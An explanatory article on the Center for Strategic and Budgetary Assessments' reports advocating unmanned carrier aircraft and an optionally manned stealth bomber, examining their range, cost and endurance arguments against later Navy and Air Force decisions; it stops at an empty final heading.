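# The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments and the case for unmanned long-range strike and carrier aircraft

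## CSBA, the range problem and the 2007–2008 case for an unmanned carrier aircraft

The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) is a Washington think tank that studies American defence strategy, weapons and military budgets. From 2007 its analysts argued that the aircraft on US carriers could not fly far enough or survive long enough to be effective against a well-defended opponent such as China, and that the Navy should add a stealthy unmanned aircraft. They later made a similar argument about the Air Force's bombers. The Navy funded an experimental aircraft of this type and flew it from a carrier, then spent years disputing what its successor should do before choosing an unmanned tanker.

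CSBA began in 1983 as the Defense Budget Project, which analysed the Reagan administration's military build-up. Andrew Krepinevich re-founded it under its present name in 1995 and still led it when the carrier reports came out. He had worked in the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's in-house group for long-range comparisons of US and foreign military power, and CSBA kept close ties with that office. Its research moved from budgets to future wars, and by the early 2000s to how China might keep American forces away from its coast. Aviation Week's *CSBA Weighs In On Bomber Design* called the organisation "moderately hawkish, well connected, future-focused".

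### Who paid for the work

Ehrhard and Work's *Range, Persistence, Stealth, and Networking* (2008), the longer of the two carrier reports, lists CSBA's income as grants and contributions from foundations, companies and individuals, plus government contracts. According to SourceWatch's *Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments*, CSBA's 2006 tax return showed revenue of $7.058 million, about half of which ($3.578 million) was payment for services. The return mentioned contracts with Defense Department agencies and "some corporations in the defense industry", but CSBA's website did not name them. The MacArthur Foundation's *Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments* page records a $750,000 grant to CSBA in 2007 for work on security challenges, the US defence posture and the costs of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

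Northrop Grumman had the most to gain from the carrier reports, since it was building the Navy's experimental unmanned aircraft. CSBA did not publish its contributors' names in 2007 and 2008, so it is not established whether the company was also funding it then. Northrop Grumman did contribute later. An openly hostile Common Dreams article (2019) reprinted CSBA's list of contributors over the previous three years, which included the company, as does CSBA's current list of sponsors over the past five years. Neither list gives amounts. The tax data in ProPublica's *Center For Strategic And Budgetary Assessments* entry divide CSBA's income by type from 2011 onwards but do not name donors.

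Common Dreams concluded that CSBA was just a lobby for the weapons industry and Western militaries. The donor list does not support so strong a conclusion about the carrier reports, because it also includes Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which make the manned fighters that an unmanned aircraft would compete with for money, and the Department of the Navy, whose caution the reports attacked. Other ties to Northrop Grumman are better documented. Barry Watts, a CSBA fellow, had directed the company's Analysis Center from 1997 to 2001, according to a biography that CSBA (2011) printed. Ehrhard and Work took some of their figures from a Northrop Grumman briefing and a conversation with its programme office, and cited both.

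CSBA answers such doubts in general terms. It says its sponsors "value and respect its independence", and a later CSBA report carries a notice that the author is solely responsible for the findings. CSBA seems to have made no statement about Northrop Grumman and the carrier aircraft in particular.

### The range problem

Anti-access/area-denial (A2/AD) is the military term for the missiles, submarines, aircraft and air defences that a country uses to keep an opponent's forces at a distance. Ehrhard and Work estimated that China's future defences would extend 1,500 to 1,600 nautical miles (nm; 1 nm is 1.852 km) from the mainland. An aircraft's combat radius is how far it can fly out, do its job and return without refuelling, a little under half its total range. The Navy's main fighter, the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet, had a radius of about 475 nm, and the Navy expected 650 nm or more from the F-35C,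 the stealthy fighter then in development. Even with a 650 nm radius, fighters from a carrier at the edge of China's defences would fall at least 850 nm short of the mainland. The carrier would have to sail within range of the missiles or have tankers refuel its aircraft in the air.

By Ehrhard and Work's count, a carrier in the early 1980s had 34 attack aircraft, all able to hit a target 600 nm away. The Navy lost that range as it moved to the shorter-ranged F/A-18, and the F-35C would do little more than restore it.

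Fuel and pilot fatigue also limited persistence, the time an aircraft can stay over or near its target area. Even with refuelling, a carrier aircraft of the time could fly for ten hours at most, and usually flew for only a few. To keep aircraft over one place around the clock, the Navy normally needed two carriers, one working days and the other nights.

Loitering inside a defence network also takes more stealth than slipping through it. A fighter that reflects little radar energy from the front can slip through if its pilot knows where the radars are and keeps the nose towards them. An aircraft that loiters must be hard to detect from every side (all-aspect stealth), and by both the low-frequency radars that search the sky and the high-frequency ones that guide missiles (broadband stealth). Ehrhard and Work held that the only proven way to achieve this was to remove the upright surfaces,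 above all the tail fins; removing the cockpit also helps.

### From N-UCAV to the X-47B

Work on unmanned combat aircraft started years before CSBA argued for putting them on carriers. In March 1999 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a project for an unmanned aircraft to attack air-defence sites, and Boeing built the X-45A for it. The Navy wanted its own version, the N-UCAV, chiefly for reconnaissance, and gave Boeing and Northrop Grumman study contracts in the summer of 2000. Northrop Grumman's first demonstrator, the X-47A, flew only once, while the two X-45As made 60 flights. An X-45A hit a ground target with an inert guided bomb in April 2004, and in February 2005 software on the two aircraft selected the better-placed one to attack an unplanned target.

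The Office of the Secretary of Defense had meanwhile ordered the services to combine their efforts, and the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems programme (J-UCAS) opened its office in October 2003. In February 2006 the Quadrennial Defense Review, the Pentagon's four-yearly statement of strategy, split J-UCAS in two. Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, told the Air Force to begin a new long-range strike system. The Navy was to build an unmanned carrier aircraft that could refuel in the air and fly farther than existing carrier aircraft.

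That order came fifteen months before the first of CSBA's two carrier reports, so Ehrhard and Work did not create the requirement. They wanted to explain why it was needed, which they thought neither the review nor the Navy had done properly, and to hold the Navy to it.

On 2 August 2007 the Navy gave Northrop Grumman a six-year, $636 million contract for the Unmanned Combat Air System Carrier Demonstration, or UCAS-D, with two aircraft of a new type, the X-47B. In 2013 an X-47B took off from a carrier and made an arrested landing on one, catching a wire across the deck with its hook. Defense Daily's *UCLASS Competitors Don't See Advantage For Northrop Grumman* said that the aircraft had "made history". The programme's aim was narrow, though. The 2007 plan covered launch, landing, taxiing and refuelling on deck, but not refuelling in the air or strikes by several aircraft together. To save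 money, the X-47B also went without the exhaust shape that best hides an engine from radar. The 2013 trials showed that a tailless unmanned aircraft could use a carrier, but did not test whether it could fight from one.

### What Ehrhard and Work proposed

Thomas Ehrhard, a senior fellow at CSBA, had written a doctoral dissertation on how the US armed services adopt unmanned aircraft. Robert Work, its vice-president for strategic studies, was later one of the Pentagon officials behind the choice of a tanker. Their first report, *The Unmanned Combat Air System Carrier Demonstration Program*, was a short paper published in May 2007, and the 2008 report made the same case at book length.

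Ehrhard and Work wrote that carrier air wings were best suited to targets 200 to 450 nm from the ship. An unmanned combat air system (UCAS) would have a combat radius of 1,500 nm or more, and could stay up for 50 to 100 hours with aerial refuelling. This endurance makes distant patrols practical. At 450 knots (nautical miles per hour), flying to a patrol area 3,250 nm away and back takes more than 14 hours. A pilot could not fly that long and still have time to patrol, but an aircraft with 50 hours of endurance could. Ehrhard and Work calculated that one squadron of 12 could keep seven patrol stations continuously occupied at 500 nm from the carrier, or five at 3,250 nm. They wanted this squadron alongside four squadrons of manned fighters, which they expected the Navy to need for a long time, including for air-to-air combat.

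The figures came from plans for the X-47B, an aircraft about 38 feet long that would take up less deck space than an older F/A-18C. It was to carry two 2,000-pound bombs or twelve 250-pound ones. Ehrhard and Work attributed most of its extra radius to a more efficient engine and to its flying-wing shape, which gives more lift for less drag and leaves more room for fuel. Little of that gain came from removing the pilot, and a slow manned flying wing might have recovered much of the lost radius too. But they pointed out that a tailless aircraft comes in to land with its nose high, so a pilot would struggle to see the deck. Removing the crew clearly increases endurance, which Owen Cote, a naval aviation specialist at MIT whom they quote, called the "one unambiguous advantage".

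### From Pearl Harbor to the Taiwan Strait

Their main example starts with a carrier at Pearl Harbor when a crisis breaks out over Taiwan. The ship puts to sea and immediately launches five UCASs. The Taiwan Strait is about 4,440 nm away, just under ten hours at 450 knots. A full load of fuel lasts around seven hours, so the aircraft refuel on the way and again at a "tanker safe line" short of the Strait. They then patrol for over six hours (over five in the 2007 paper), facing Chinese air defences, before they need fuel again. Relief flights follow, and patrols are in place days before a carrier with manned aircraft could have come within range. An F-35C making the same trip would need four more refuellings, and would then have to land in Taiwan or Okinawa because its pilot would be exhausted.

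The flight time is distance divided by speed, but the six hours on patrol are harder to reproduce. With seven hours of fuel, six hours on patrol leave one for flying in from the tanker and back, which puts the tanker about 225 nm from the patrol area. The J-UCAS requirement for the X-47B had been much more modest, only two hours of loitering at 1,000 nm. Ehrhard and Work expected an operational aircraft to outperform the demonstrator, and flying slowly on patrol would make the fuel last longer. But they also wanted the carriers to stay more than 850 nm out at first, beyond the unrefuelled reach of Chinese land-based fighters, and the example seems to need a tanker, a large aircraft with no stealth, much closer than that.

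The tankers also need airfields. They belong to the Air Force and fly from Guam or Japan. Elsewhere in the same report, Ehrhard and Work warn that political and operational constraints would hamper the use of bases in Japan, and that Chinese analysts talk openly of attacking US bases, including those on Guam. One of their main arguments for carriers is that carriers do not depend on foreign airfields. Yet in the Pearl Harbor example the aircraft depend, through their tankers, on a handful of fixed airfields that China would have every reason to hit first. An aircraft with longer range needs fewer tankers, which is a real gain, but it still cannot make this flight without any.

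The other large assumption in the calculations is that a satellite network can support everything the aircraft do. Cote worried that an enemy could attack the data links between an unmanned aircraft and its human operators. Ehrhard and Work replied that every modern combat aircraft, including the F-35, relies on such links, and that UCAS-D could test them against jamming. This answers only part of the objection. If an F-35's links fail, its pilot can still look at a ship and decide whether to attack it, but an unmanned aircraft would have to rely on its software. That may be enough for a fixed target with known coordinates, but in the Strait the aircraft would have to find and hit moving ships. The evidence that software could handle anything like this was a 2005 trial with two X-45As, which Ehrhard and Work themselves called "the very first step". They asked for more research on automatic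 target recognition.

Some of the claims about combat power also look generous. Five aircraft would together carry ten large bombs or 60 small ones. Each aircraft was to cover a circle of 200 nm radius and strike anything in it within 15 minutes of sighting, a figure from the Northrop Grumman briefing. At 450 knots an aircraft needs nearly 27 minutes to fly 200 nm, so it could strike in time only if the target were closer or the weapon flew much of the distance itself.

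### Why the Navy held back

Ehrhard and Work thought the main obstacle was the Navy's own pilots. They called the UCAS a disruptive technology, one that threatens the people who run the existing system, and found few active-duty officers willing to champion it. Their best evidence was a Navy aviation plan from August 2007, the same month as the UCAS-D contract. The plan made the operational aircraft part of F/A-XX, a replacement for the Super Hornet due around 2025, and left open whether F/A-XX would have a pilot. Under J-UCAS, the Navy had planned to have its first unmanned version in service by 2015.

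They contrasted this with the Navy of the 1920s and 1930s, which took aircraft to sea before it had suitable ships, tactics or even capable aeroplanes. In their account, officers then asked for reasons why aircraft should *not* go to sea, whereas carrier aviators now insisted that unmanned aircraft "earn their way" aboard.

The aviators had reasonable concerns, and Ehrhard and Work reported them fairly. A carrier's flight deck is a moving 4.5-acre airfield where crews fuel, arm, launch and recover some 70 aircraft at close quarters. An aircraft that malfunctions there can kill people and put the ship out of action. Rear Admiral Anthony Winns explained why the Navy put carrier suitability first: "We've never done that before with a vehicle shaped quite like these."

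The Navy had also had trouble with unmanned aircraft before. In the 1960s it modified more than 100 ships to operate DASH, a small unmanned helicopter that carried torpedoes, without fully developing the flight controls or training enough competent operators. It lost over half of the 746 it bought. One retired captain recalled that carrier pilots "did not want to be in the air with that crazy thing". A trial of reconnaissance drones flown from carriers in 1969 and 1970 ended after some 30 flights because fitting them into the pace of combat operations would have taken more time. DASH is at least as good a precedent for the UCAS as the biplanes of the 1920s, and it is a reason to develop the UCAS slowly.

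Ehrhard and Work acknowledged that Congress, not the Navy, caused the first big delay. The Navy asked for $239 million for UCAS-D in fiscal year 2007, a Senate committee voted to give it nothing, and the final figure was $100 million, which pushed the carrier trials back from 2011 to 2013. They nonetheless asked Congress and the Secretary of Defense's office to fund the programme in full, consider paying to recover the two lost years, and restore the test of refuelling in flight. They considered the test a cheap addition because DARPA had already shown with a modified F/A-18 that a computer could steer an aircraft's fuel probe into a tanker's trailing hose. Without the test, the 50-hour patrols they envisaged would remain unproven.

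They had some support among naval aviators. John Nathman, a retired admiral and former head of naval aviation, wrote in 2007 that unmanned aircraft should be a big part of "the next revolution in strike warfare". Serving aviators stayed quiet or were hostile. In mid-2008 Ehrhard told Flight International that the odds of the Navy cancelling UCAS-D in the next budget were "more than 50:50", and Work compared such a decision to a submariner turning down nuclear power. The programme manager, Captain Martin Deppe, said that the work was "executing as planned", and the Navy was then requesting almost $276 million for the following year. The pessimism proved wrong, at least about the demonstrator, because the Navy kept the programme going until the X-47B had landed on a carrier.

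## Gunzinger's 2010 report and the optionally manned bomber

In September 2010 CSBA extended its argument about range and stealth from the Navy's carriers to the Air Force's bombers, in a report by Mark Gunzinger, a retired Air Force colonel who had just advised the service on the 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review. *Sustaining America's Strategic Advantage in Long-Range Strike* (Gunzinger 2010) called for up to 100 stealth bombers that could fly with or without a crew ("optionally manned"), and for an unmanned carrier aircraft much like the one Ehrhard and Work had proposed.

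### Planning for nearby wars

Gunzinger traced the problem to the early 1990s, when Pentagon planners sized their forces for two regional wars at nearly the same time, both resembling the 1991 Gulf War. They assumed safe airfields close to the enemy, weak air defences and reliable communications, so they expected bombers to matter mainly in the first days, before the fighters arrived. Gunzinger acknowledged in a footnote that he had led the Air Force's work on bomber numbers for the 1993 review that adopted this reasoning.

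In 2010, the Pentagon planned to spend $78 billion on fighter programmes over five years and $9.2 billion on long-range strike. CSBA (2010) complained in a press release that the Pentagon preferred short-range stealthy aircraft and long-endurance drones without stealth to aircraft that combined range with stealth.

The Air Force had 162 bombers, but only its 20 B-2s could enter heavily defended airspace, and Gunzinger expected at most 16 of them to be available at once. Beijing is about 2,200 nautical miles from Guam, and the missile fields at Delingha in central China are 700 farther. Chinese missiles threatened the airfields closer to China. Many of the targets were also mobile. A Russian-made S-300 anti-aircraft battery, for example, can fire five minutes after it stops. Allied air forces attacked an average of 961 aimpoints a day in the 1991 Gulf War, and Gunzinger thought a campaign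 against China might be ten or more times larger.

Gunzinger wanted a bomber that could fly 4,000 to 5,000 nm between refuellings, giving it a combat radius of 2,000 to 2,500 nm. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated in 2006 that such a bomber could reach targets anywhere in the world, but that estimate assumed a final refuelling only 100 nm outside the enemy's border. Gunzinger gave the range of Russia's S-400 anti-aircraft missile as 400 km, or 216 nm. Keeping the tanker beyond that range would use up little of the bomber's radius, but enemy fighters could force the tanker much farther back.

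### Four options

Gunzinger set out four ways to spend the money. All of them included the naval UCAS, a new cruise missile and a small stock of very fast long-range missiles for the most urgent targets. The differences lay in what to do about bombers:

1. Wait until the mid-2020s to decide on a new bomber. This would spare the budget in the near term and let technology mature, but new aircraft would not arrive until about 2040.
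2. Buy a non-stealthy bomber first, to launch missiles from outside enemy defences, and leave a stealthy one until the 2040s.
3. Buy a stealthy bomber first and keep the old bombers as missile carriers.
4. Replace every existing bomber with a stealthy one.

Gunzinger chose the third option because the most urgent gap was in getting through air defences. The B-52s and B-1s could go on launching missiles for another thirty years, so the second option would wastefully replace aircraft that still worked. The fourth would use expensive stealth aircraft against targets that did not need them. Gunzinger did not put a total price on any of the four options, so his ranking depends on a judgement about which gap would cause problems first.

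Much of Gunzinger's design was already under public discussion for the Air Force's next bomber, including an optional crew, a range of at least 4,000 nm, a payload of 20,000 to 40,000 lb and a fleet of around 100. He chose the bottom of the payload range, asked for stealth from every direction and insisted that the bomber be able to find and attack targets without help from other aircraft. The Air Force disagreed on this last point. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2010), it wanted to save money by relying on other aircraft's sensors, and did not want a "lone wolf". Gunzinger replied that an enemy might cut the bomber off from them.

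Gunzinger also wanted a new stealthy aircraft to support the bomber by jamming enemy radars. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sooner, Not Later* reported that he called the Pentagon's plans for electronic attack "inadequate". His cost estimate for the bomber fleet does not include the jamming aircraft.

### Why keep a cockpit in the bomber?

Gunzinger agreed with Ehrhard and Work that the carrier aircraft should have no pilot, but he reached a different conclusion for the bomber because it is larger. A one-person cockpit weighs about 3,000 lb, which would add a fifth to the weight of an X-47B. A two-person cockpit, with its ejection seats, oxygen and controls, weighs about 6,000 lb. That is about 4% of the empty weight of an aircraft the size of a B-2, and 6% for the smaller bomber he recommended, which would weigh 100,000 lb empty. The price of large aircraft rises roughly in line with their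 weight, so removing the cockpit from a B-2-sized aircraft would save only about 4% of its price.

Removing the cockpit would not make a large bomber much stealthier either, since the weapons bay largely determines its size. Ehrhard and Work had pointed out a further problem on carriers, where a pilot landing a tailless aircraft has a poor view of the deck.

Gunzinger worried most that an enemy might attack an unmanned bomber's communications links, a concern Cote had raised about the carrier aircraft. Without those links, a bomber using the software of 2010 would be little more than a reusable cruise missile, unable to find a launcher that had moved or tell a real one from a good decoy. He wrote that judging whether a strike would cause unacceptable collateral damage was "well beyond the state of the art in artificial intelligence". He quoted an Air Force general, Philip Breedlove, who warned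 that drones had succeeded only in "an absolutely, completely, uncontested environment". Nuclear safety rules also seemed to require a crew. An optionally manned bomber could carry a crew on such missions and fly without one on very long or very dangerous ones.

Most of these objections apply equally to the carrier aircraft. In one of Gunzinger's examples, 12 aircraft based on the X-47B keep five patrol stations occupied along an enemy coast, looking for mobile targets, while their carrier stays 1,500 nm away. These aircraft would face the same jamming and decoys with nobody on board. Gunzinger did not explain why this was acceptable for a carrier aircraft but not for a bomber. The best answer may be that a bomber can do its mission with a crew, whereas a carrier aircraft with a pilot could not fly patrols that long.

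Gunzinger also underestimated the drawbacks of making the crew optional. An optionally manned bomber carries the weight of a cockpit on every flight and needs the back-up systems of an unmanned aircraft. He expected a large unmanned aircraft to require a year or more of extra testing, yet he judged the difference in cost between manned, unmanned and optionally manned versions to be negligible.

Gunzinger wrote that if an unmanned aircraft flew for 50 hours instead of 18, the mean time between critical failures would have to increase by 250% to keep an 80% chance of success. That increase is too large if failures occur at random and at a constant rate. The chance of completing a flight of *t* hours is then e^(−*t*/*M*), where *M* is the mean time between failures. For an 80% chance, *M* must be about 81 hours for the 18-hour flight and 224 hours for the 50-hour one, an increase of about 180%.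 He may have meant 250% *of* the original figure, which is closer but still below the correct value of about 280%. The requirement rises because the flight is longer, so a manned bomber on a 50-hour flight would need the same reliability, except where its crew could work around a fault.

### A hundred small bombers or fifty large ones

The B-2 cost about $2 billion per aircraft, including development, and the Air Force ended up with 20 instead of the planned 132. Gunzinger wanted to avoid a repeat by halving the payload. The table below gives his estimates for two fleets in 2007 dollars. The last row applies his assumptions about availability and flying rate to both.

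| | 100 smaller bombers | 50 larger bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Payload of each | 20,000 lb | 40,000 lb |
| Empty weight of each | 100,000 lb | 126,000 lb |
| Development | $16.2 billion | $19.7 billion |
| Production | $30 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Total | $46 billion | $44 billion |
| 2,000-lb bombs delivered per day | 448 | 448 |

Gunzinger gave the figure of 448 bombs a day only for the smaller bombers. He assumed that 80 of the 100 would be available, each carrying eight bombs and flying 0.7 sorties a day (80 × 8 × 0.7). He compared this with about 180 bombs a day from 16 B-2s. The comparison shows that a large new fleet can deliver more than a small old one, but not that the new aircraft should be small. If 40 of the 50 larger bombers were available, each carrying 16 bombs, they would also deliver 448 a day (40 × 16 × 0.7), and the fleet would cost $2 billion less.

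The case for the smaller bomber therefore depends on the number of aircraft. A hundred bombers can search twice the area that fifty can and attack from more directions, and each loss would be 1% of the fleet instead of 2%. Gunzinger also argued that accurate weapons had made tonnage less important, since a 20,000-lb payload could include up to 70 small guided bombs. This is a good argument if the main difficulty is finding mobile launchers, but a weaker one for a campaign against thousands of fixed targets.

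Gunzinger did not pursue the alternative of buying a hundred of the larger bombers, which by his own prices would cost $56 billion. For 22% more than the $46 billion cost of a hundred smaller ones, the Air Force would get the same number of aircraft to search with and twice as many bombs. He could reasonably object on budget grounds, since the Pentagon was struggling to find even $46 billion.

A smaller payload also rules out the biggest bombs. The Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a 30,000-lb bomb for destroying deeply buried bunkers, was about to enter service on the B-2. Gunzinger advised against designing the new bomber to carry it, and noted reports that the Air Force might buy only ten or twelve of the bombs. He suggested developing a 5,000-lb weapon with the same effect, so that the smaller bomber could carry four.

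### Bombers against cruise missiles

A cruise missile, which flies only once, cost $1.5 million to $2 million in 2010. A guided bomb cost about $22,000 but needed an aircraft to carry it to the target. Whether missiles or a bomber would be cheaper depends on how much bombing a country expects to do. Gunzinger used a 2010 paper by Thomas Hamilton of RAND, a research organisation, to compare one bomber flying every day of a war with 12 cruise missiles fired every day. The bomber became cheaper if the country fought for more than about 20 days in 30 years, which would take 240 missiles. The comparison left out the cost of the aircraft or ships that would launch the missiles, which favoured the missiles, and the cost of developing the bomber, which favoured the bomber.

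Hamilton's fuller study, which RAND published in 2012 with Air Force funding, included both. It assumed $20 billion to develop a bomber and $600 million to buy each one, twice the production cost in Gunzinger's estimate. The alternative was a converted airliner carrying 50 missiles, at $5 billion to develop and $100 million each, with two missiles used per strike. The number of days of war at which the costs are equal is

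*D* = 3,797/*I* + 5.75

where *I* is the number of strikes per day. The first term reflects the bomber's higher development cost, which matters less as the number of strikes rises. The second is the time the bombers need to repay their purchase price. (There is a small mistake in the second term: Hamilton's own inputs give about 4.8 days, which slightly helps the bomber.)

In a campaign with 1,343 strikes a day, the rate of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the bomber becomes cheaper than missiles in less than nine days. That campaign lasted 22 days. The bombing of Iraq in December 1998 lasted four days and averaged 173 strikes a day, a rate at which a new bomber would need about four weeks to become cheaper. Missiles are therefore the cheaper choice for a country that expects only short campaigns.

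Hamilton deliberately left out range and survivability, and his formula has no term for bombers shot down. At his prices, each bomber lost costs as much as 300 missiles. The economic case for the bomber therefore assumes that its stealth works, which is the point most in dispute. The Mitchell Institute (2020), an air-power think tank that Gunzinger later joined, also concluded that penetrating bombers cost less than long-range missiles, but his connection to it makes this hardly independent support.

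Gunzinger wanted cruise missiles for fixed targets in the most heavily defended areas and wherever sending an aircraft was too dangerous, but he objected to relying on them alone. A subsonic missile takes nearly two hours to fly 1,000 nm, long enough for a mobile launcher to fire and hide, and its warhead is too small for the deepest bunkers. An enemy that faced only missiles could also concentrate on stopping them, or wait for the United States to run out.

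### The B-21

In January 2011, less than four months after the report came out, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced a new nuclear-capable stealth bomber that could fly with or without a pilot on board. The plan's resemblance to Gunzinger's third option is weak evidence of his influence, because the bomber's main features had been under discussion before he wrote the report.

Northrop Grumman won the contract in 2015, and its bomber, the B-21 Raider, first flew in November 2023. It first released a weapon in November 2026, according to *US Air Force B-21 Raider completes first weapons release test* (Singsit, 2026). *New US B-21 Raider stealth bomber passes major weapons milestone* (Cook, 2026) reported that the Air Force plans to buy at least 100 and expects the first at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota in 2027. Gunzinger had wanted the bomber in service by the mid-2020s. A new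 assembly line is meant to support a 25% increase in annual production capacity, according to *U.S. Air Force and Northrop Grumman Break Ground on New B-21 Raider* (D'Urso, 2026).

Gunzinger was right about the number of bombers but underestimated their price. The Pentagon set a ceiling for the B-21 of $550 million per aircraft in 2010 dollars, averaged over 100 aircraft and excluding development. The Air Force later gave the equivalent as $692 million in 2022 dollars. Gunzinger's estimate comes to $300 million per aircraft on the same basis, in 2007 dollars, and three years of inflation explain little of the gap. Some of the difference may be because the B-21 is larger than the bomber in his estimate, but its payload is secret.

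The option to fly without a crew has mattered less than the 2010 report suggested. When Northrop Grumman unveiled the bomber in December 2022, the Air Force said the design allowed for uncrewed flight but it had not decided to use the option. In 2025 the head of its bomber command recommended a crew of one pilot and one weapon systems officer.

The Air Force also considered an unmanned aircraft to accompany the B-21. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in July 2022 that one with a range similar to the bomber's did not look cost-effective. This fits Gunzinger's point that leaving out the crew saves little on a large aircraft, although Kendall was discussing an escort, not an unmanned version of the bomber.

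For its fighters, the Air Force went ahead with unmanned escorts, called collaborative combat aircraft. The first two types, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, flew in August and October 2025. Software does much of the flying, while a person in a nearby fighter assigns their tasks and decides whether to use weapons. Gunzinger doubted in 2010 that software could handle complex combat flying, and these aircraft have already weakened that part of his case. They are a poor test of his worry about lost links, because they are designed to work close to the people directing them, while a bomber alone over central China would have no one nearby to direct it.

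Events in 2025 challenged Gunzinger's advice about the 30,000-lb Massive Ordnance Penetrator. On 22 June seven B-2s dropped 14 of the bombs on Iranian nuclear sites, 12 of them at Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain. That was more than the ten or twelve Gunzinger had thought the Air Force might ever buy. The 5,000-lb replacement he hoped for did not exist, so only the B-2 could do the job. His plan did keep the B-2 in service, and Israel had already badly damaged Iran's air defences, so the raid did not require a new bomber. But the B-2 will eventually retire, and the bomb's successor may also be too heavy for the bomber Gunzinger proposed. When the Air Force asked industry for ideas for a successor in 2024, it allowed a warhead of up to 22,000 lb, which that bomber could not carry.

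## The dispute over the UCLASS requirements, 2011–2014

While Northrop Grumman was preparing the X-47B for carrier trials, the Navy was planning an aircraft to go into service after it, under a programme called Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS). The Navy first planned a drone that could survive over defended territory, roughly what CSBA had wanted in 2008. By 2014 the plan was for an affordable surveillance aircraft with a few bombs, and CSBA was trying to get the change reversed.

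### From contested to permissive airspace

The Joint Requirements Oversight Council decides what new American weapons must be able to do. Its voting members are the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and one general or admiral from each of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. In June 2011 the council approved a first UCLASS document. The Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015) quotes it as describing a "persistent, survivable" aircraft for surveillance and precision strike, and lists the intended environment as "highly contested".

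The council changed course in 2012, when it issued a memorandum putting cost and schedule first. A Joint Staff chronology in the House Armed Services Committee's *Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS) Requirements Assessment* (2015) dates the memorandum to June, but the Congressional Research Service dates it to December. On 19 December the council set new tasks for UCLASS aircraft. Without refuelling, they were to keep two patrol stations, or "orbits", continuously occupied at 600 nm from the carrier, or one at 1,200 nm, or strike a target 2,000 nm away. They would work mainly in undefended or lightly defended airspace and support other forces against stronger defences. The aircraft needed for one 600-nm orbit were to cost no more than $150 million, excluding development. Dyke Weatherington, the Pentagon's director of unmanned warfare, attributed the loss of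 striking power to tight budgets.

In April 2014 the Navy issued a classified draft request for proposals to industry. The main requirements made public were about 14 hours of flight without refuelling and an internal payload of at least 1,000 lb. The Navy still promised a more capable aircraft later. Ray Mabus, the Secretary of the Navy, had written in January that the programme would end with an aircraft able to strike in contested airspace.

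The 14-hour figure comes from the carrier's flight schedule. A carrier normally launches and lands aircraft for 12 hours, then closes its deck for 12. A drone that takes off just before the deck closes must stay on station until the deck reopens and a replacement can launch and reach it, and then fly home. At 450 knots, each 600-nm leg takes an hour and twenty minutes, so the whole flight lasts about 14 hours and 40 minutes. The Navy's exact figure was 13.6 hours, which suggests that it assumed a flying day about an hour longer.

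### Martinage's case against the draft

Robert Martinage of CSBA, a former Deputy Under Secretary of the Navy, criticized the draft. He had read earlier versions in office, but not the latest one. His *Statement Before the House Armed Services Subcommittee on Seapower and Projection Forces* (2014) argued that the Navy had picked the wrong problem by focusing on watching the sea around the carrier and finding targets for its fighters. He thought the harder problem was how to hit well-defended targets from a carrier 1,000 miles or more away, which Ehrhard and Work had raised. The posted draft of his statement is dated 19 June 2014, and he testified on 16 July.

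In *Maintaining the Relevance of the Future Carrier Air Wing* (The National Interest, 2014), Martinage divided Pentagon opinion into four schools. One wanted a carrier drone for counter-terrorism, in case the United States lost the land bases its armed drones flew from. Another wanted more surveillance around the carriers. A third would accept a weaker aircraft if that overcame resistance among naval aviators and got an unmanned aircraft onto carriers. The fourth, which included Martinage, wanted a stealthy strike aircraft. He wrote that the feared loss of bases had not happened, while the threat to carriers was growing.

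His technical argument starts from the size of the ship, which limits the size of the aircraft. Endurance is the fuel on board divided by the rate at which the engine burns it. More fuel leaves less room for bombs. Burning it more slowly requires long, slender wings, which create less drag, and an engine that moves a large volume of air. Such an engine needs a wide intake, and its spinning fan strongly reflects radar waves that enter. Stealth designers hide the fan behind a curved duct, which takes up space and wastes some power. They also angle the wings to send reflections away from the radar, so they cannot design the wings for fuel economy alone.

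Engineers can add radar-absorbing coatings, sensors and new types of weapon later, but changing the wings, the duct or the volume of the weapons bay would amount to building a new aircraft. Martinage therefore held that the Navy could not "buy back" stealth and payload in a later version. Ronald O'Rourke, a naval specialist at the Congressional Research Service, told the subcommittee that many aircraft had grown over time, and gave the F/A-18 as the largest example. But the Super Hornet is a larger aircraft than earlier F/A-18s, so it is weak evidence that the Navy could have enlarged a finished design.

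Martinage called his alternative a "balanced" design:

| | Navy's plan, 2014 | Martinage's design |
|---|---|---|
| Endurance without refuelling | about 14 hours | 8–10 hours |
| Internal payload | 1,000 lb at first, 2,000 lb as a later goal | 3,000–4,000 lb |
| Refuelling in the air | fittings at first, use later | required from the start, for missions of 24–48 hours |
| Stealth | classified, with room to improve | all-aspect and broadband from the start |

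### Do the balanced design's numbers work?

In Martinage's main example, an aircraft with 8 to 10 hours of endurance flies from a carrier 1,000 miles from the target area, stays on station for three to four hours and returns with fuel to spare. If these are nautical miles, the round trip takes 4.4 hours at 450 knots. A 10-hour aircraft then has 5.6 hours left, enough for four hours on station and a comfortable reserve. An 8-hour aircraft has 3.6 hours left, so after three hours on station it has only about half an hour of fuel for finding the ship and landing.

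The distance in the example is also at the low end of Martinage's estimate. In written answers after the hearing, he expected carriers to operate 1,000 to 1,500 nm from an enemy's coast in the 2020s. From 1,500 nm, the round trip takes 6.7 hours, which leaves an aircraft with 8 hours of endurance little time to search. Extra endurance would therefore help a strike aircraft as well as a surveillance one.

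Refuelling is meant to solve this, and Martinage estimated five to seven hours on station between visits to a tanker. He wrote that Chinese fighters could force tankers to stay as much as 750 to 1,000 nm away. At those distances, an aircraft with 10 hours' endurance would have 5.6 to 6.7 hours on station, and one with 8 hours' endurance would have 3.6 to 4.7, before setting aside any fuel reserve. His estimate therefore fits the longer-ranged version of his design, or operations against a weaker enemy than China. Like Ehrhard and Work's flight from Pearl Harbor, it also depends on Air Force tankers and their airfields.

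### The Navy's reply on stealth and weapons

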